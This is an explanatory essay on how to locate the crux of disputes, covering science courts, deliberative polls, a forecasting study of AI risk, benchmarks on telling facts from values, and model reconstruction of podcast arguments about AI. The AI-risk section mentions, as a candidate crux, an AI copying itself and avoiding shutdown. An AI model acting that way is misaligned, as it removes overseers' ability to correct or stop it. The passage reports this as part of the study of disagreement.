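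### A court for facts

In 1967, the American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal way to divide disputes. In a *science court*, expert advocates for each side would submit factual claims, and a referee would find out which ones the other side accepted. The advocates would then argue over the rest in front of scientist-judges from neighbouring fields, who would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. In 1976, a government task force recommended testing the idea, but no agency ever ran the full procedure.

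*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes a small test of using a neutral referee, whose job is close to the one we might give a language model. The dispute was over high-voltage power lines in New York and Minnesota. Marino and Becker, two scientists at a hospital in Syracuse, argued that the electromagnetic fields around the lines might harm people, while four other experts thought the lines were safe. The two sides had disagreed since 1974 with almost no direct contact. Mazur, acting as referee, wrote to all six and asked them to help list the facts in dispute.

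Only Marino and Becker sent a list, which made three claims: that the fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields are likely to cause them, and that nobody can show such effects to be harmless. The other experts objected that nobody could test these claims. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no threshold, and refuting the first claim would require proving that no effect was possible.

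Mazur passed on the criticisms, and Marino and Becker rewrote the list. They now claimed that people who had lived for as little as five years near a 765-kilovolt line of a given design would differ from similar people who hadn't. They named four kinds of difference (growth, biological stress, the nervous and cardiovascular systems, and behaviour) and gave measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four opposing experts found this claim specific enough to call false. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested further improvements, and the fourth didn't comment.

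The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one of their opponents considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur he did not. Such mistakes are probably common. MacCoun cites research in which each side in a dispute assumed its own view was objective and its opponents' was ideological, and overestimated how far apart the two sides were.

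Critics of the science court say that nobody can fully separate facts from values. Mazur and colleagues reply that removing the blatant value judgements is enough, because values that every side shares, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, do no harm in a factual claim. This standard is sensible for practical purposes, but a referee who hears from only two sides may miss a value that a third side would reject.

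The more serious problem was that, once there was a usable list, the experts who thought the lines safe refused to debate it. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and others worried that a hearing would lend their opponents credibility or might "go wrong". Mazur and colleagues took this to mean that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals. Farmers along the route, for instance, objected to being forced to sell their land, and no finding about electromagnetic fields would have resolved that objection. Mazur and colleagues still thought a ruling on the facts worthwhile, because people who hadn't yet taken a side could use it.

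Mazur's test involved six experts and one controversy, and two of the three people who judged it a success were parties to the dispute. But it shows that a referee can turn a loaded claim into a testable one by passing criticisms back and forth, which a model given only one letter from each side can't do.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation researchers often aim for something less than agreement. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) call it *meta-consensus*, which roughly means agreement on what the disagreement is about. People might accept each other's values as legitimate, accept each other's factual beliefs as credible, or agree on which options to choose from. Frances and Oscar would have some meta-consensus if he granted that saving drug users' lives is a serious aim, she granted that it is reasonable to expect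 a rise in disorder, and both agreed that the options were one large site, a van and no site.

One of their main cases is a citizens' jury held in Australia in 2000. Twelve residents of Far North Queensland spent four days considering what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest. Before and after, each juror ranked a set of statements about the issue and then the policy options. For each of the 66 possible pairs of jurors, the researchers compared how similar the two jurors' views were with how similar their choices were.

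If people's conclusions follow from their views, two jurors with similar views should make similar choices. Similarity in views matched similarity in choices much more closely after the four days than before. So at the start, jurors' beliefs and values were a rather poor guide to what they wanted done. Dryzek and Niemeyer think symbolic arguments in the public debate had distorted the jurors' earlier choices. With only twelve jurors, the result is suggestive at most. But the measure is useful because it can show that people's stated views don't explain their choices, even when no one knows the true reasons.

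*Deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, use larger groups. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a few days of moderated discussion and questions to experts, and survey them again. The first one brought about 300 people to Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime, which is a factual belief, fell from 57% to 38%.

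List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for something like meta-consensus in these polls. In the pattern they looked for, the options can be lined up, for example from no site to a large site, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. People then disagree about which option is best while agreeing on how the options are ordered. Deliberation usually brought people's rankings closer to this pattern, especially on issues that had previously received little public attention. The change was smaller on issues that had already been widely discussed, perhaps because people had already worked out what the dispute was about.

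These polls show that people can change their minds and organise their preferences better with help. They are less informative about why, because participants get the briefing papers, the experts and the discussion together. A policy opinion can also shift because of a change in either beliefs or values.

### Eight weeks on the risk from AI

The most thorough attempt to find cruxes between two opposed groups was about a forecast, so the question itself contained no value dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts on AI or related risks. The eleven "concerned" participants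 were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made forecasts on the 33 most promising.

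Here a crux was a question, usually one that would be answered by 2030, whose answer was expected to change people's forecasts of catastrophe the most. This is narrower than our definition, because an event that would completely change someone's mind counts for little if it almost certainly won't happen.

The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

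One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it did, the skeptics would worry more, and if it didn't, the concerned would worry less. But learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. For the concerned, they were about progress in making AI systems safe, and for the skeptics, they were about lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power.

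Some of this follows from arithmetic. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%. The skeptics therefore couldn't expect any question that resolves by 2030 to move them far. The participants may also have missed the best questions.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, though a few participants still felt misunderstood. The groups also had similar views on some questions about AI. Both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The skeptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%.

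Rosenberg and colleagues think that part of the remaining disagreement was a difference in worldview. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on theory. This difference doesn't fit neatly under facts or values. How far to trust a long argument is a question about evidence, so a tool that sorted every disagreement into factual or evaluative would probably label it factual and recommend more research, even though no single observation would settle it.

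The disagreement may also matter less for policy than the gap between the estimates suggests. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Resolving the gap might not change that person's view of what governments should do.

There were only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. But people can be stubborn about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

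### Checking a model against people

To test whether a model can find the crux of a dispute, we need to know what the crux is. The death-penalty survey shows why the parties' own stated reasons are an unreliable answer key. A respondent might list deterrence, cost and justice, and a model that named deterrence would match the list even if the respondent's conclusion didn't depend on it. A model that said "this person would support the death penalty even if it deterred nobody" might be marked wrong despite being right.

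Asking people what would change their mind is better, because their answers concern the crux rather than reasons in general. But these answers are still predictions, which people may give partly to show loyalty, as Graham and Yair's respondents did. A stronger check is to record someone's verdict, give them good evidence on the supposed crux and see whether the verdict changes. We would also have to ask whether they believed the evidence. If Oscar reads that a similar site caused no disorder and still opposes this one, disorder may not be his crux, or he may think the study was bad.

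Another option is to invent the dispute. In the table of Frances's and Oscar's results, we know that their forecasts are the crux because we chose the numbers, so we can check a model's answer when it reads letters written from those numbers. But invented people are simpler than real ones. Their values don't influence their beliefs, and they never say "mandatory" just to express anger.

Human scores also need careful interpretation. A model that sorts 90% of Pew's statements correctly would beat the American public's 69%, but many respondents were guessing and some of the labels are debatable. There is no comparable human score for finding cruxes. The closest evidence comes from the AI-risk project, where 22 capable people had eight weeks and professional moderators. One of the best questions they found would close about 5% of the gap.

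## Can language models tell a claim of fact from a claim of value?

Before a model can find the crux of a dispute, it has to distinguish the factual claims from the claims about values. The simplest test is to give it one claim at a time and ask it to label each as fact or value.

### Labelling single claims

*Argument mining* is the use of computers to find the claims in a text, label them and work out which ones support which. Researchers train and test their programs on collections of text that people have already labelled. One of these, the Cornell eRulemaking Corpus, contains 731 comments that members of the public posted on an online forum about proposed regulations. They are probably much like the letters Frances and Oscar's council receives. *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings* (2023) describes the five labels:

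| Label | Share of claims | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 45% | A value judgement that makes no specific proposal |
| Testimony | 21% | An objective claim from the writer's own experience |
| Policy | 17% | A proposal for a specific course of action |
| Fact | 16% | A claim that objective evidence can verify |
| Reference | 1% | A source that the writer cites |

These labels don't quite match our terms. "Fact" and "testimony" both cover factual claims and together make up 37% of the corpus. "Policy" covers calls for action, such as "The city should open the site". Two people may disagree about such a claim because of their values, their forecasts or both, and the label doesn't distinguish these cases.

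Some sentences fit the labels badly. Suppose Oscar writes, "I step over needles every morning." The rules classify this as "testimony" because he knows it from experience, although anyone could check it by walking down his street. If he writes, "The site enables drug use," a labeller who notices the causal claim will choose "fact", and one who notices the blame will choose "value". Because the rules allow only one label, either choice leaves out part of what he said. Frances might write, "We should help people before they die in an alley." This is "policy" if "help" counts as a specific proposal and "value" if it doesn't. Neither label records her assumption that people will die in alleys without help.

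Other studies apply a single label to much longer texts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), for example, uses a model to label each online post as fact, value or policy, according to the claim the post ultimately defends.

### How often do labellers agree?

A program that labelled every claim in the Cornell test set "value" would be right 44% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% or 60% is less impressive than it sounds. How often people agree on the labels also matters, since we can't expect a model to match labels that people assign inconsistently.

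*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) provides a comparison from law, although its labels distinguish types of legal argument rather than facts and values. Two people labelled the first, last and main arguments in legal submissions. Their agreement was between 0.42 and 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model chose the right label for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last arguments and 50% of main arguments. The main argument, the closest of the three to a crux, was the hardest to label for both the people and the model.

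The two people also counted the arguments in each submission, but their counts matched in only one case out of 50, because one of them divided the text more finely. Anyone labelling the claims in Oscar's letter has the same problem, since they must first decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

*Subjectivity detection* is a similar task with only two labels, subjective and objective. In the CheckThat! evaluations, research teams compete to assign these labels to sentences from news articles. The usual score is macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed sentences and false alarms, and gives the two labels equal weight. If the labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5.

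Results vary widely between languages. The classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), trained on the 2023 data, has F1 scores of 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. In 2025 the organisers added languages for which they supplied no training examples. The system that came first in Greek, described in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini, 2025), scored only 0.51. It used models far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, so its score isn't a good estimate of what a current chatbot could do.

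Even a perfect score would not show that a program can separate facts from values. "Anyone with eyes can see that crime has exploded" sounds subjective, but it makes a factual claim that police records could refute. "The interests of residents come before those of visitors" is a value claim, though its tone is calm. A program that relied on emotional language would probably misclassify both.

### Who is likely to get the job, and who should?

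A model might label claims correctly and still mix facts with values when it answers a question. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* with their Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, a set of 697 pairs of invented people in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. The two people in each pair have identical qualifications or records but differ in race, gender, class or age, and usually in more than one. Candidate A belongs to a group that has historically done better, such as upper-class white men, and Candidate B to a group that has done worse.

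The model sees each pair under two framings. The descriptive prompt asks what is most likely to happen to the two people in the real world. The normative prompt puts the model in charge and asks what should happen. For each framing, Bhargava and colleagues counted how often the model gave the two people the same outcome or declined to choose between them. They then calculated

Separation = share of equal decisions − share of equal predictions

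A model scores +1 if it always predicts discrimination but never discriminates in its own decisions, and 0 if equal treatment is as common in its predictions as in its decisions. In the customer-service scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 gave both customers the same outcome in every decision but predicted the same outcome only 2% of the time, so it scored +0.98.

In 255 of the scenarios, including all those about hiring and housing, the normative prompt also said, "You must select one candidate." A model could then treat the candidates equally only by disobeying. Bhargava and colleagues therefore ran these prompts again without that sentence:

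| Model | Average separation | Without the forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.5's negative score comes from the forced choice. In hiring, it predicted equal outcomes in all 150 scenarios, but when told to select someone, it did so in 66, which gives −0.44. Without that instruction, it treated the candidates equally in nearly every scenario under both framings. Older bias tests hardly distinguish these models. On one, BBQ, all six scored between 91% and 95%.

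Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged which candidate each answer favoured. One of the researchers judged 720 of the same answers without seeing Opus 4.8's judgements and agreed with 98.8% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agreed with 99.2%. Both judges are newer than the Claude and GPT models tested, so the scores may not apply to the companies' later models.

### How much depends on the prompt?

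The scores depend on how clearly the prompt is worded as a question of fact or of value. Bhargava and colleagues removed single words from a simplified version of the prompts, using 20 scenarios from each area. Removing "should" hardly changed the scores, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. But when "likely" was removed, GPT-OSS 120B's average fell from +0.51 to +0.06, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to third. The descriptive prompt still included "in the real world", but models more often answered it by giving both people the same outcome.

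This matters for real disputes because people seldom say whether they are asking about facts or values. "What does someone like him get for loitering?" could be a request for a prediction of the punishment or for a judgment of what would be fair.

Candidate A always came first in the main test. When Bhargava and colleagues listed Candidate B first, the ranking of the models stayed the same and no average moved by more than 0.15. But when a model had to pick one person for a job or a home, it tended to pick whoever came first. In hiring, Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the privileged candidate in the original order and the marginalised candidate in the reverse order, so the original order alone might have suggested that it was biased in favour of white applicants. Averaged over both orders, the hiring choices of all six models leaned towards the marginalised candidate.

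Giving the candidates names lowered Sonnet's separation in hiring from +0.15 to −0.08, although its average over all six areas was still +0.44.

### Is equal treatment the right standard?

The benchmark counts equal treatment as the right decision when two people have the same qualifications. Bhargava and colleagues take this standard from American anti-discrimination law and from field experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications. They acknowledge that the standard is contested. Supporters of affirmative action, for example, may think an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates should prefer the one from the disadvantaged group.

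Bhargava and colleagues argue that the separation score is meaningful on either view because it ignores which candidate a model favours. We think this is only partly right. Suppose a model always predicts that an employer will pick Candidate A but says that the employer should pick Candidate B. The model has separated the two questions completely, but it scores 0 because neither its predictions nor its decisions treat the candidates equally. Opus 4.6 favoured opposite candidates under the two framings in 16% of all scenarios, and none of these scenarios raised its score. The score therefore measures whether a model predicts unequal treatment but decides to treat the candidates equally, which is narrower than telling facts from values.

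The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate. In one scenario, two defendants have pleaded guilty to loitering, and the probation department has recommended the same fine and community service for both. The descriptive prompt asks what sentence is most likely for each. If judges followed such recommendations for 95% of white defendants and 85% of Black defendants, the disparity would be serious, but the most likely sentence would still be the same for both. A model that predicted this would be correct but would lose marks. In the criminal-justice scenarios, GPT-5.5 always predicted equal outcomes and Opus 4.6 did so only 5% of the time, but we can't tell from the scores which was closer to the truth.

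GPT-5.5's equal predictions are harder to defend in hiring, where the question is which of two people will get the interview and even a small disparity should determine the answer. The model may interpret the question correctly and still avoid predicting that someone will lose out because of race. But a tenant who asks whether landlords are likely to turn her down needs a prediction of what they will do, and a model that answers as if landlords were fair gives her a value judgment instead.

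### When an estimate drifts towards an ideal

Values can also affect a number a model gives as an example. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, 2024) told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing". They listed the hours that a hundred people spent on it, about 45 on average, and gave each person a grade from A+ to D−. More hours earned a better grade in one version and a worse grade in another.

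When asked for the average number of hours, GPT-4 gave about 45 whether more or fewer hours earned better grades. When asked to pick a sample number of hours, it gave 46.7 on average if more was better and 36.5 if fewer was better. The shift disappeared when the best grade went to people near the average, or when the grades were random or absent. So GPT-4 could work out the average, but its samples moved towards the better-graded numbers. Telling the model to avoid this bias did not remove it.

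Sivaprasad and colleagues found the same tendency with familiar quantities. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a sample value of each quantity, and in 304 of 444 cases the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. People do something similar. In an earlier study, participants put the average number of sugary drinks a person has in a week at 9.2 and the ideal at 2.4, and gave 5.9 as their sample. But the model's ideals sometimes differed from people's, and in an early comparison its shifts were uncorrelated with theirs.

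These experiments used GPT-4 and other models of its time, and newer ones may behave differently. Models also have trouble sampling in general. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model should have picked evenly among several options, it gave the same one more than 94% of the time. That could make any single example unrepresentative, though it wouldn't explain why GPT-4's examples followed the grades. To find out how many overdoses happen at sites like the one she supports, Frances should ask for an average or a range rather than for "a typical site".

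One possible source of such drift is the training that rewards a model for answers people approve of, which companies add after the model has learned to continue text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, with one model in each pair having had this training and the other not. They tested how well the models predicted about 10,000 decisions people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The models without the training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues think the training makes models predict the behaviour people endorse, whereas real players bluff and retaliate.

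The models with the extra training still did better at predicting games played only once, by about four to one, and choices between lotteries, by about two to one. People's choices in the one-shot games were closer to what theory recommends, so predictions of sensible behaviour were more often right. The repeated games seem the better comparison for a dispute like Frances and Oscar's, because dealers, residents and police will keep reacting to one another for years.

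### Two meanings of "must"

A word like "must" can express a duty or a conclusion from evidence. "The staff must be nurses" might state a rule about whom the site can hire or a guess based on their uniforms. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models reason about obligation and permission with how well they reason about what is certain or possible.

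Reasoning about obligation and reasoning about knowledge share many patterns. For example, if you are obliged to answer a question, you are permitted to answer it, and if it is certain that the climate is changing, it is possible that it is changing. Ozeki and colleagues wrote 640 short problems about obligation and 480 matching ones about knowledge, then added 480 of each kind with two premises. Some problems used everyday content, some contradicted common sense and some contained made-up words.

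Even the best models were often inconsistent. They might accept that whatever is obligatory is permitted but reject the equivalent claim that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory. The models were not reliably better at reasoning about either obligations or knowledge, though psychologists commonly assume that people reason better about obligations. Like people, the models were swayed by whether a conclusion agreed with common sense. They had particular trouble with negation, which is worrying for disputes in which one side often just denies what the other has said.

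Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of English. One test question is whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health." The benchmark's answer is yes, but many people would say no, because "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to.

A model could also do well on all of these problems without being able to tell a duty from an inference in someone's letter. Ozeki and colleagues compared scores on the two kinds of problem but didn't ask the models to say which kind each problem was.

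### When one sentence does both jobs

In all of these tests, the researchers have already mostly separated the factual questions from the value questions. In the labelling tasks, the model assigns one label to one claim. Bhargava and colleagues ask for a prediction in one prompt and a decision in another, about two people whose qualifications nobody disputes. None of the tests asks a model to separate the factual claims from the value claims in an argument that mixes them.

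Suppose Oscar writes, "This street has done its share, and the site will finish it off." In the first half, he claims that there is a limit to what a city can fairly ask of one street. In the second, he predicts more disorder. A labeller could be marked correct for calling the whole sentence a value claim. But Frances could accept one claim and reject the other, and a single label would not help her find out which she disagrees with.

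## Can language models find where two opposed arguments part?

To find out whether Frances rejects Oscar's limit on what a street should bear or his forecast of disorder, we have to break each side's argument into premises and see which conflict. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to do this for arguments about the risks of AI. This is the most direct attempt that we found.

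The arguments come from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. The episodes run from April 2018 to March 2026. Most guests appeared separately, so the models have to compare arguments from people who may never have responded to each other.

### Breaking an argument into premises

The models first summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, and give every premise one of five types. The examples here are ours:

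| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Eleven people in the city died of overdoses last year |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Overdoses will rise next year |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | Trained staff prevent deaths |
| Definitional | What a word covers | Supervising an injection counts as enabling it |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Disorder in the street is bad |

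In our terms, the first three types are all factual claims, and an evaluative premise is a value claim.

Three operators link the premises. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow shows that one thing leads to another, and a caret attaches a value judgement to a statement. We could write one of Oscar's arguments as

(((The site will attract dealers + dealers leave needles) ⇒ more disorder) ^ disorder is bad) ⇒ the city should not open the site

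Most people in Oscar's position would not bother to say that disorder is bad. The models therefore add implicit premises, on the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent.

Two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, do each task independently. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the "integrator", compares their answers with the source material and produces the final version, which may differ from both answers. The process yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. A typical argument had five premises.

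### Comparing two arguments

Koçak and colleagues compared arguments about human extinction, jobs, and AI companionship (AI's effects on human relationships). On each topic, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker.

The models first check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair. If so, the pair doesn't count as a disagreement. This test excluded only 18% of the pairs on extinction, but 63% of those on jobs and 74% of those on companionship. For instance, someone can believe both that AI companions comfort lonely people and that companies will use them to manipulate children.

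In the remaining pairs, the models look for *divergences*, which are incompatible claims about the same thing, one from each argument. They label each divergence with one of the five types. They then classify it as *derivative* if it would disappear once the speakers settled one of the others, and as a *root* if it would not.

For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely. The models found seven divergences between the two views. Four were derivative, because they depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

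A root is not necessarily a crux, because settling it would leave the speakers with fewer points of conflict but might not change their conclusions.

### Altman and Dalio on jobs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the optimist in one of the pairs on jobs. As the models reconstruct his argument, he says that every technological revolution eliminates some jobs, improves others and creates new ones. He says AI will do the same, that some of the new jobs are hard to imagine today, and that society and individuals will become much richer. He also thinks it is good to move people from worse jobs to better ones and to make work more creative. He concludes that the transition is no cause for concern.

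In a much earlier episode, the investor Ray Dalio argues that automation displaces workers, widens gaps in wealth and opportunity, and leads to polarisation, disenfranchisement and unequal education. He accepts that automation is beneficial on average but expects it to accelerate, and he thinks computers can probably do almost any mental work better than people, except inventing.

The models add three implicit premises to Dalio's argument. The first is that polarisation and the other social effects are serious harms that threaten stability. The second is that a situation that harms many people calls for emergency action even if it benefits the average person. The third is that the harms will not go away without deliberate policy. Dalio concludes that the displacement of workers is an emergency that needs a serious plan.

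Nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, so the pair counts as a disagreement. The models find four divergences and classify all of them as roots:

| Question | Altman's premise | Dalio's premise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will gain? | Society and individuals will become much richer | Automation widens gaps in wealth and opportunity | Causal |
| Will the labour market correct itself? | AI will create new jobs | The harms will persist without deliberate policy (implicit) | Causal |
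| Is the transition desirable? | Moving people to better jobs is good | Polarisation, disenfranchisement and unequal education are serious harms (implicit) | Evaluative |
| Is it an emergency? | Moving people to better jobs is good | Harm to many people calls for emergency action (implicit) | Evaluative |

Koçak and colleagues point out that both men expect jobs to disappear. They describe the pair as rare in disagreeing as much about values as about causal mechanisms. They suggest that evidence could resolve the causal disagreement, while the disagreement about values would need negotiation.

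We doubt that the value divergences are roots of the dispute. Altman could agree that polarisation is a serious harm, and Dalio could agree that better jobs are good, so these premises are compatible. The two men seem to differ mainly over which outcome AI will bring. If they agreed that new jobs would appear and that everyone would share the gains, Dalio would have little reason to call the situation an emergency. The value divergences would then be derivative by the researchers' own test.

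Altman may instead think that higher average living standards justify serious harm to the workers left behind. In that case the two men disagree about values, but Altman's reconstructed argument doesn't include that view. Even the first causal root is not a strict contradiction, since everyone can become richer while the gap between rich and poor grows. The four roots would be good questions to put to the two men, but the even split doesn't show that half of their dispute is about values.

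### The results for three debates

Some types of premise are more common than others, so Koçak and colleagues compare the roots with a base rate. If forecasts make up a fifth of the premises in two arguments, and divergences arise at random, about a fifth of the divergences should be forecasts.

The table gives each type's share of the roots, then its base rate. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points.

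| Type | Extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0% vs 38.6% (−23.5 to −15.6) | 7.5% vs 33.8% (−32.8 to −21.1) | 6.9% vs 34.2% (−32.6 to −21.4) |
| Forecast | 25.7% vs 10.7% (+11.1 to +19.0) | 47.8% vs 18.9% (+18.4 to +40.2) | 10.7% vs 12.1% (−7.9 to +7.0) |
| Causal | 40.1% vs 28.6% (+6.4 to +16.9) | 37.8% vs 29.0% (+0.4 to +17.3) | 42.3% vs 24.0% (+3.3 to +33.5) |
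| Definitional | 4.0% vs 5.5% (−3.9 to +1.5) | 0.2% vs 2.5% (−4.0 to −0.7) | 10.4% vs 4.1% (−1.1 to +16.7) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% vs 16.6% (−7.9 to −2.7) | 6.7% vs 15.8% (−12.5 to −4.9) | 29.6% vs 25.6% (−8.8 to +17.2) |

The guests cited many facts about the past and present but seldom disagreed about them. On extinction and jobs, they disagreed mostly about causes and about what will happen, which we also count as factual disputes. Together, the first three rows show that factual claims account for 85% of the roots on extinction, 93% on jobs and 60% on companionship.

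Values account for a much larger share of the roots on companionship than on the other two topics. But the guests also used more value premises when they discussed companionship, and values' share of the roots exceeds that base rate by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Koçak and colleagues emphasise a larger excess of 7.8 points, which counts derivative divergences as well as roots. They acknowledge that this isn't statistically significant either, since its interval runs from −4.8 to +20.6.

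The intervals are wide because the 255 pairs on companionship come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, so one unusual argument can affect many pairs. The researchers allow for this by resampling conclusions rather than pairs. A standard test that treated the pairs as independent would have made the 7.8-point excess look highly significant.

The result for values on extinction depends on how the models separated roots from derivative divergences. Values make up 16.1% of all divergences on extinction, close to their base rate of 16.6%. So the guests disagreed about values roughly as often as we would expect from how often they used them, but the models tended to classify these disagreements as consequences of something else. That classification is uncertain, since both workers agreed with GPT-4.1's final decision about what was a root for only 72.5% of the divergences on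 extinction.

### Filling in what people leave unsaid

Most conclusions (76%) rested on an argument with at least one implicit premise. The models classified 42.5% of value premises as implicit, but only 9.1% of factual premises and 4.9% of forecasts. The results about values therefore depend much more on what the models inferred.

People also find this kind of inference difficult. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked trained annotators to look for arguments with a missing premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. In one of their examples, a person refuses the vaccine because "one day I want to have babies". The missing premise is that vaccines cause infertility, which is a factual claim.

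The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on whether an argument had a missing part was 0.516. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 across batches of tweets, mostly because different people labelled different batches. Most of the annotators found doing this work for more than two hours a day excruciating.

Logic alone can't identify the missing premise, because a trivial premise can always complete an argument. If Oscar writes, "The site will cause disorder, so the city should not open it," we can add, "If the site will cause disorder, the city should not open it." This makes the argument valid but doesn't show how Oscar weighs disorder against deaths. If we instead add, "A city should never allow more disorder, whatever the benefit," the premise is more informative, but we may be attributing to Oscar a view he doesn't hold. Pastor and Oostdijk reduce this risk by requiring annotators to name a recognised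 pattern of argument that the premise would complete.

Language models can connect a premise to almost any conclusion. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for one set of intermediate steps leading to the claim and another leading to its opposite or to a neutral statement. They used both sets to test whether a logic program could pick out the helpful steps. But a model that can argue in either direction on request can also write a plausible premise that the speaker never believed.

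A model may also identify someone's conclusion correctly but mistake the reason for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models give for their judgements. In one item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for selling them a nice truck. The human annotators thought this reasonable because they saw the praise as a fair return for good service, while many models looked for a more formal entitlement. If a model looked for a formal entitlement in Oscar's letter, it might attribute his opposition to the residents' legal rights when he was thinking of what neighbours owe each other.

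Models may also use too few value premises. In *DOCKET* (2026), 4.5% of the arguments in public comments written by GPT-5 mini were about values, compared with 26.6% in comments by people. This is only weak evidence about how a model would complete someone else's argument, because writing comments is a different task from reading them.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that a text-based method could miss values people don't state. They reply that their models recover implicit premises, and that the eight-week collaboration between people with opposed forecasts of AI catastrophe also found mostly factual disagreement. That finding supports their result on extinction, but the collaboration started from a purely factual question and didn't cover jobs or companionship.

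The first reply is weaker, because the models add a value premise only to arguments they classify as needing one. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's reconstructed arguments contain no value premises, stated or implicit. The researchers are surely right that both men regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun argues that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Someone could believe both and still have to decide how much risk we should accept. That is partly a question about values, as it was for the two agencies that judged the same chemical differently.

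### How reliable are the labels?

Two doctoral students extracted arguments from thirty of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they reviewed a new version, accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, and found nothing fabricated.

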